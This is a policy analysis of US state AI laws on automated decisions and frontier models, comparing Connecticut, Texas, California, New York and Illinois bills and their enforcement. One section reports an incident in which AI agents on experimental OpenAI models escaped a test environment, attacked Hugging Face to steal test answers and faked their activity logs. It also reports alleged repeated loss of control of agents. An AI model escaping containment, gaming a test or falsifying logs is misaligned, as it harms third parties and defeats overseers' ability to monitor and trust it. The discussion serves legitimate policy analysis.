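Law firms disagreed about whether Connecticut's act requires companies to carry out risk assessments and set up governance programs. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) said that it requires both. A day later, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) wrote in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* that it requires neither for employment decisions.

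The statute supports Marmor and colleagues. It requires an impact assessment only from state agencies that acquire AI technology, not from private companies. The agencies must post the assessment online at least 60 days before they start using the technology.

Faegre Drinker also describes a presumption of reasonable care, duties for "integrators" and a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations. None of these is in the act, but they closely match the committee version of SB 2 from 2025, so the firm may have mixed up the two texts.

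Marmor and colleagues seem to have made a similar mistake by relying on an earlier draft of SB 5. They write that rejected applicants get an explanation and a chance to correct their data, but the enacted text does not provide these. The summary in National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) follows the final text more closely.

Both law firms called the act "comprehensive" in their headlines. It covers many subjects, but it sets separate rules for particular products and uses and has no general duty that covers them all.

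### What SB 2 had that SB 5 lacks

The committee version of SB 2 from 2025 contained several protections that are missing from SB 5:

- a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination
- coverage of housing, lending, education, insurance, health care, and legal and government services
- a risk management program, an impact assessment and a yearly check of each tool for discrimination
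- a report to the attorney general if a tool had discriminated against at least 1,000 people
- reasons for a rejection, and a chance to correct personal data and appeal
- documentation from the developers of general-purpose models

Senators had already removed most of these in May 2025, but the version they passed still covered housing, loans and education, and gave people reasons for decisions and a limited right to appeal. SB 5 is therefore weaker on automated decisions than the bill the House let die that year.

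A Hartford landlord who uses a tenant-scoring tool has no duties under SB 5's rules on automated decisions, but rejected tenants can use the state privacy law, as amended by SB 1295 in 2025, to correct wrong information and have the decision reconsidered. SB 5 does require that job applicants be told in advance about an automated hiring tool, but Marmor and colleagues note that the privacy law's opt-out right does not apply to employment. Neither law guarantees applicants an explanation.

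SB 5 was stronger in early April. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the committee draft had separate rules for adverse employment decisions and barred employers from using a tool in a way that caused them to discriminate. It would also have let parents sue over violations of the chatbot rules for minors. The Senate's amendment removed all three provisions. CBIA, a business association, worked throughout the process to "narrow, clarify, or limit" provisions and still had serious concerns about the result, according to its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026).

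### How Lamont came to help write it

Lamont had threatened to veto both versions of SB 2. This time he wrote the bill with Attorney General William Tong and Senator James Maroney, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). All three presented it as a response to federal inaction. Lamont said, "we can no longer wait for Washington, D.C ...".

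Two years earlier, he had opposed each state setting its own AI rules. WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* reports that he changed his position after realizing how little the federal government and social media companies were doing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had not passed a general AI law in 2024 either, when he still opposed state rules.

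The bill had also moved toward what Lamont wanted. His own 2025 proposal included a regulatory sandbox and a statement that discrimination law applies to AI. SB 5 requires a plan for a sandbox and bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. It also includes protections for children, which Lamont and Tong emphasized most when Lamont signed it.

One of Lamont's main objections to SB 2, that Connecticut would have to go first, also no longer applied. Marmor and colleagues list eight other states with laws on companion chatbots.

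Timing also helped. In 2025, House leaders waited to hear whether Lamont approved of a last-minute rewrite. In 2026, Maroney worked with the governor's office on the text, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill nine days after it reached the House calendar. The public record doesn't show which of the three men asked to remove the rules on adverse decisions. Lamont's earlier objections make his office a plausible source of the request, but business groups also wanted a narrower bill.

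### Texas replaces reasonable care with intent

In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It followed the high-risk template, including the duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. It also imposed duties on *distributors*, firms that bring an AI system to market but did not build it. Critics, including free-market groups, compared the bill to Colorado's law and the European Union's AI Act.

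Capriglione filed a much narrower bill, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. Instead, it bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

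Suppose a Dallas landlord uses a tool that rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others. Under HB 1709, the landlord and the software firm would have had to look for such a problem and take reasonable precautions against it. Under HB 149, the attorney general has to show that one of them meant to discriminate. That will be very hard if nobody compared the rejection rates. The applicants may still have a claim under federal housing law.

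An intent standard also gives companies a reason not to test. A landlord who finds the gap and keeps using the tool looks more culpable than one who never checked. HB 149 partly offsets this incentive with a defense for companies that find a violation through testing, or that substantially comply with a recognized risk framework and find the violation through an internal review.

Intentional discrimination was already illegal in most of the areas that matter, so this ban mainly adds a new enforcer and larger penalties. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations. Companies have 60 days to fix a violation. After that, they owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation they could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that can't be fixed. Virginia's HB 2094 required far more of companies but had a maximum penalty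 of $10,000.

HB 149 also bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Government agencies can't use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Agencies must also tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, and health care providers must disclose AI used in treatment. The act doesn't require private landlords or employers to make these disclosures.

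### California's two "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's successor law came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another narrow bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote SB 7, which covered only the workplace. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) records six rounds of amendments between March and September of that year.

Newsom shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers, but he thought the bill's notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to businesses that used harmless tools. He also thought its limits on how employers could use tools were too broad, and he wanted to see how well new state privacy regulations worked before he approved another law.

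McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Employment* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

| Rule | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
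|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer uses a tool | Yes, usually 30 days ahead | None |
| Discipline or dismissal based only on a tool | Banned | Banned |
| Human check if the employer relied mainly on a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Notice after such a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No such limit |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the data |
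| Independent contractors | Covered | Probably not covered |

The first change is the largest. SB 7 would have required notices about many tools that never harmed anyone, while SB 947 requires a notice only after an employer has relied mainly on a tool to discipline or dismiss someone. This directly addresses Newsom's complaint about harmless tools.

McNerney gave up more as SB 947 moved through the legislature. The March version also covered "deactivation", app companies' term for cutting off a driver or courier (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). The final rules apply to employees, although the word "deactivation" remains in one enforcement clause, apparently by oversight. The version the Senate first approved would also have banned tools that use workers' personal information to predict their behavior (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *CA Senate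 Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*). The final text bans only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) shows how the human check works. Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses software that tracks how fast employees pack boxes and recommends firing one of them. If the warehouse relies mainly on the software, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, or with the data the software used. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate or misleading, the warehouse can't use it to fire the employee.

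A dismissed employee must get written notice that the warehouse relied mainly on software and that a person reviewed the decision. She can then ask for a description of her data. If the state brings a case and shows that the warehouse used a tool in the decision, the warehouse has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely mainly on the tool. Putting the burden of proof on the warehouse helps workers, who rarely know how an employer reached a decision.

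The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used, which weakens the check. Rechecking the packing records could reveal a calculation error, but not that the scanner had been broken all week. The penalty is also only $500 per violation, so a warehouse that wrongly fired 20 people might owe $10,000. Courts can also award damages, which employers may care about more.

### The laws side by side

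| Law | Decisions covered | Rule on discrimination | Required check | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2, 2025 committee version (failed) | Jobs, housing, loans, health care and others | Reasonable care to prevent it | Impact assessment and yearly review | Notice, reasons, correction, appeal over wrong data |
| Texas HB 149 | Any | Ban on intentional discrimination | None | Notice from government agencies and health care providers |
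| Connecticut SB 5 | Jobs | Existing law; using a tool is no defense | None for private firms | Notice before the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Jobs, housing, loans and others | Existing law | None | Notice, explanation, correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
| California SB 947 | Mainly discipline and dismissal | Ban on using a tool to break civil rights law | Human check of individual decisions | Notice after the decision, description of data |
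| California privacy regulations | Jobs and important consumer decisions | Existing law | Risk assessment | Notice, access to information, correction, opt-out or appeal |

California's privacy regulations, in the last row, are an exception to the retreat from risk assessments. Marmor and colleagues report that the regulations require these assessments and that the rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the regulations under an existing privacy law, so they needed neither a new vote in the legislature nor Newsom's signature. The assessments are mainly about privacy, and the regulations cover only businesses subject to that law. Still, the regulations require more risk assessment than any of the successor laws, and SB 947 explicitly leaves them in force.

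### Which kinds of rules survived

Disclosure rules, child safety rules and rules for a single sector did best. SB 5 combines all three. General duties to prevent discrimination mostly failed, and Texas kept only a ban on intentional discrimination.

SB 947 fits part of this pattern because it covers only the workplace. But it goes well beyond disclosure by barring employers from letting software alone decide whom to fire, even if they send every required notice. Connecticut's chatbot rules also restrict what companies can do. So governors will sometimes accept more than transparency requirements.

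Governors accepted limits on specific conduct but not open-ended duties to look for harm. An employer can tell fairly easily whether a person reviewed a dismissal, but will find it harder to know whether it has taken reasonable care against every foreseeable kind of discrimination. Specific rules also make it easier for governors to see what they are agreeing to.

AB 1018, California's broader bill on automated decisions, failed in the same week that SB 947 passed. Many more industries had a reason to object to AB 1018, while SB 947 mainly affected employers and had the support of organized labor. Workplace rules may therefore have succeeded as much because of union support as because of how the bills were written.

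Child safety rules were popular in both parties, and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws proposed leaving child safety to the states. Adding such rules to a bill made it harder to oppose. There are too few laws to separate the effect of their subject from the effect of their wording.

### Did narrowing fix the bills or empty them?

Supporters of the narrower laws can point to faults that narrowing fixed. SB 2, as the Senate passed it in 2025, covered any output "capable of altering" a decision, while SB 5 requires that the output "meaningfully alters the outcome". SB 5's notices also take little work because an employer can reuse one template for thousands of applicants, whereas the committee version of SB 2 would have required a new assessment every year. SB 7 had a similar fault. Workers who got a notice about every scheduling or sorting tool might soon have stopped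 reading the notices, including important ones.

The narrower laws also don't require small firms to make judgments beyond their ability. A ten-person company can tell an applicant which tool it uses, but it probably can't establish whether the tool's training data was biased.

The case against narrowing is that discrimination often shows up only when groups are compared. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, and it advances 240 of the men (40 percent) and 80 of the women (20 percent). Under SB 5, all 1,000 applicants get the same notice. They know that software assessed them, but they can't see that it advanced men at twice the rate of women. SB 2's yearly review would have required the employer to check for this kind of disparity.

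Having a person check each decision doesn't solve the problem either. In the Fresno warehouse, the software might correctly report that an employee with a back injury packs fewer boxes. The reviewer would confirm the figure, and the dismissal could go ahead. If every injured employee were dismissed this way, each review could be accurate even though the warehouse had unlawfully failed to accommodate their disabilities. SB 947 bans using a tool to violate civil rights law, but it doesn't require anyone to look for patterns across decisions.

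Employers remain liable under existing discrimination law, as SB 5 makes explicit, but the dropped duties would have produced much of the evidence for a lawsuit. Dropping them therefore removed the most important protection against group discrimination, though the new laws in Colorado and California kept much of the protection against wrong data and automatic dismissals.

It is less certain that the old duties would have worked. No state ever enforced them, and a company could have filed a cursory assessment that found no problems. Legislators could also have passed a narrower version that required large employers to compare pass rates for different groups once a year and publish the results. That requirement would have been as specific as anything in SB 947. New York City's hiring law already requires something close to this, but few of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked had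 posted an audit. Part of the reason is that employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a state that copied the idea would also need a way to check those decisions.

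## What later laws on frontier models kept and dropped

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a lighter bill on the same subject by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and its duty of reasonable care. In July 2026 Illinois brought the audits back, though its auditors will mainly check whether companies follow plans they write themselves.

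### The expert group Newsom appointed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise the state on AI guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group made a strong case for new disclosure rules, although the bill's supporters had some reason to expect advice that favored leaving the industry alone, since Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

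Legislators who act before there is good evidence of a danger may require useless precautions, but if they wait for the evidence, they may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended rules that produce evidence. These rules would require companies to publish how they test and secure their models, give legal protection to employees who report dangers, let outside researchers examine models, and set up a way to collect reports of things that went wrong.

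They also argued that evidence can include more than past harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. To show the value of outside checks, they cited tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products, and energy companies, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. They said they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

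When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI can do. Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence had grown since then. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from documents the companies had chosen to publish and could have stopped publishing at any time.

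The group was also less troubled than Newsom by size thresholds, which it called "often imperfect but necessary". But it thought the state would have to revise or replace any fixed thresholds, because DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's advice. Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the bill with Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the law Newsom signed (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

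| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Only those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Published with redactions; developer must take reasonable care | Published; developer must follow its own plan |
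| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

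The switch from training cost to revenue changes which companies must write a safety plan. A start-up that spends $150 million training a model but earns only $50 million a year would have faced all of SB 1047's requirements. SB 53 requires it to report serious incidents but not to publish a safety plan. A company that earns $2 billion a year and trains a model of the same size for $60 million would have been exempt from SB 1047, but SB 53 covers it fully. This partly addresses falling training costs, but SB 53 still leaves out the small, specialized models that Newsom worried about.

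Both bills center on a safety plan, but SB 1047 would have set a standard for the plan and SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, companies only have to describe whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, according to an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Suppose a developer's plan promises two weeks of testing before each release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the developer tests for only one week, it breaks the law, but if it had promised one week, it would be in compliance even if every expert thought that was too short. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue that one week was not reasonable care.

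SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish its plan, failing to report an incident, or departing from the plan, even if nobody gets hurt. Under SB 1047, the state could rarely have fined a company unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. But SB 53's penalties are much smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $100 million under SB 1047.

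Legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 late in the process, before the final vote. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*, written before the bill passed, lists the audits among the bill's requirements and calls it a transparency bill rather than a liability bill. Removing them departed significantly from the expert group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues wanted outsiders to verify what companies disclose, but without the audits, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their disclosures.

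### Why the same governor signed

The legislature's support had barely changed. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The outcomes differed because Newsom was willing to sign SB 53 but not SB 1047.

SB 53 doesn't meet most of the objections in Newsom's veto message, including those about size and high-risk uses. It does much more to meet his objection about evidence, since incident reports and published plans show the state what the companies and their models are doing. Newsom could also present the bill as the product of his own experts. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that it built on their work.

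SB 53 probably became law mainly because it would cost companies little. Many leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to keep publishing plans and to follow them. No company had to prove that its model was safe enough to release. When Newsom signed the law, he praised it for keeping California ahead on innovation while adding safeguards, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

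OpenAI still lobbied against SB 53, warning Newsom in a public letter in August 2025 that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. The law's main duties, however, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 tentative support, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

A year later OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.

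Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but also that the protections might be necessary. The rules could realistically have that effect if California later extends them to smaller companies. At the current revenue threshold, the cost would fall on rivals that can afford it about as well as OpenAI can. OpenAI had also begun to pay for such safeguards itself, and said they caused great cost and delay to its research. That gives it a commercial reason to want its large competitors to pay for them too.

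### New York passes a stronger bill and then amends it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

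Governor Kathy Hochul did not veto the bill. New York governors can use a *chapter amendment*, in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass specified changes in the next session. This gives the governor much of the power of a veto threat, with the advantage that the bill has already passed and its exact text is known. Legislators can refuse, but then they risk a veto.

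Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on agreed terms that removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the test based on training cost with California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law's duties start in January 2027.

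New York's amended RAISE Act is largely California's SB 53 with faster reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats both laws and the later Illinois law as versions of one template. Assemblymember Alex Bores got the RAISE Act enacted, but Governor Hochul removed the part that could have stopped a model's release.

### Illinois brings back the auditor

Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, as the third state law of its kind and the first with that requirement. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026), and the House passed it soon afterwards. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

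Most of the Illinois act copies laws in California and New York. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must publish a safety plan and report on new models before releasing them. According to BillTrack50, companies must also submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, give auditors access, and publish audit results. The act also prevents Illinois cities from making their own AI rules. This spares companies from having to follow different rules in each city, which may have made the audits easier for them to accept.

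Illinois has restored the auditor that SB 1047 would have required, but not the reasonable care standard that would have made the audit most demanding. Levy describes the Illinois auditor's job as reviewing whether developers comply with their own policies. If a developer promised one week of weapons testing and did one week, the auditor should find no fault. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with that bill's safety provisions, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters, and those provisions included taking reasonable care.

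Even a limited audit could give companies a reason to run tests and keep the records, since an outsider will read them. It might also lead companies to write vaguer plans, because it's hard to show that a company broke a promise to conduct "appropriate" testing. Nobody will know which effect is larger for some time. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028.

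Few other states have followed. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers, and a similar bill in Utah stalled after the White House opposed it. In September 2026, Massachusetts was considering a bill that could be stronger than the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to PYMNTS. Those three laws may still reach most of the important developers, because a developer can't easily run different safety programs in different states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

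### Verification laws in California, Connecticut and Virginia

Three states have passed laws on *independent verification*, in which the state recognizes private organizations that check AI systems. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that California joined Connecticut and Virginia by enacting SB 813 and AB 1405.

These laws don't seem to require frontier developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask a state-approved body to certify its model. The certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in some lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a bill requiring auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, but it didn't require anyone to hire them. WilmerHale advises companies that outside verification "may become" a more important part of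 compliance, which suggests that the enacted laws don't already require it.

The evidence for Connecticut is better. Brennen notes that its legislators did not require third-party audits of frontier developers. Virginia's law is harder to classify, but DLA Piper (2026) also described Illinois as the first state to require audits of AI models.

In a voluntary system, companies that expect to pass are the most likely to pay for verification, and careless ones can decline. The system works better if customers, insurers or courts treat unverified companies worse. California's rules for auditors may also make it more practical to require audits later, because a state can't sensibly require thousands of hours of auditing from a profession that barely exists.

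Newsom accepted mandatory audits and private lawsuits in a law protecting children, though SB 53 doesn't require audits to prevent a catastrophe. SB 1119, which he signed on September 10, 2026, makes companies that operate companion chatbots pay for independent child safety audits and lets a harmed child or the child's parents sue.

### The Hugging Face attack falls below California's reporting threshold

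SB 53 faced its first serious test within seven months of taking effect, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Over roughly two and a half days, about 700 agents tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI didn't have to report any of this to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count in limited circumstances. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the state's conclusion debatable. But an attack that damages only computer systems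 can easily fall outside SB 53.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and its text gives him a reasonable case. The bill defined an incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers did not increase that risk. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his bill should not have been vetoed.

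It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take extra precautions. A yearly audit might still have missed a flaw in one testing environment.

An audit would have helped more with finding out afterwards what had happened. Most of what the public knows came from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal right to see records could have refused such conditions. The investigators learned what they did because OpenAI was willing to let them in, which is awkward for SB 53's supporters.

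Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats in Congress, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate this kind of risk. But Congress had passed no such law by the time of the attack, so any rules in the meantime had to come from the states.

### Enforcement, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The public record shows no penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that the company denied it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office would not confirm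 or deny an investigation. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he did not bring a claim under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Courts can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could still affect the case indirectly.

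Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

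The older laws carry small fines per violation but strong remedies. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants court orders changing how it operates. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Bonta would have to show that OpenAI had failed to meet a specific duty under that law, such as following its published plan.

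Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law a few days before Bonta sued, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. States without a frontier law have also acted. Pennsylvania joined 14 others in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

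These cases show that a state can sue an AI developer without a special statute, and opponents of SB 1047 could cite them as proof that existing law is enough. But Bonta had to wait until after an attack, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. A duty to keep records and show them to an auditor would have addressed that problem in advance.

### Do narrow laws lead to stricter ones?

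Supporters of a narrow first law think it makes the next step easier, and Illinois is their best example. Its legislators took their definitions and thresholds from California and New York. They didn't have to decide again which models to cover or what a safety plan is, so the debate was mostly about one addition, the audit. Members of both parties voted for it before the Hugging Face attack, so they weren't reacting to that scandal.

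A spokesperson for Newsom similarly told Mission Local that California's SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law makes some provision for this, since the state's technology department can advise legislators on which companies to cover, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI's request for stricter rules suggests that a company's opposition can soften once it has operated under a law, although the attack more likely explains OpenAI's change of mind.

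New York suggests the opposite. Its legislature had already passed a stronger bill than SB 53, and Hochul used the lighter California law as a model to weaken it. A narrow law can thus become the standard response to anyone who wants stricter rules. The same spokesperson mentioned SB 53 mainly to dismiss the complaint that Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has promoted a plan to align states around a common standard, which would reduce compliance costs but also make a state like Illinois look responsible for the patchwork of laws.

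Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were both considering bills with yearly outside audits. That was months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the audit idea did not come from that law. The narrow laws may have made the Illinois bill easier to pass, but its sponsors already wanted audits. Pritzker accepted the extra requirement, whereas Hochul had insisted on a lighter law, but a difference between two governors is weak evidence for a general rule.

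A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That matches the delay for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026. The first ones in Illinois are due to begin in January 2028.
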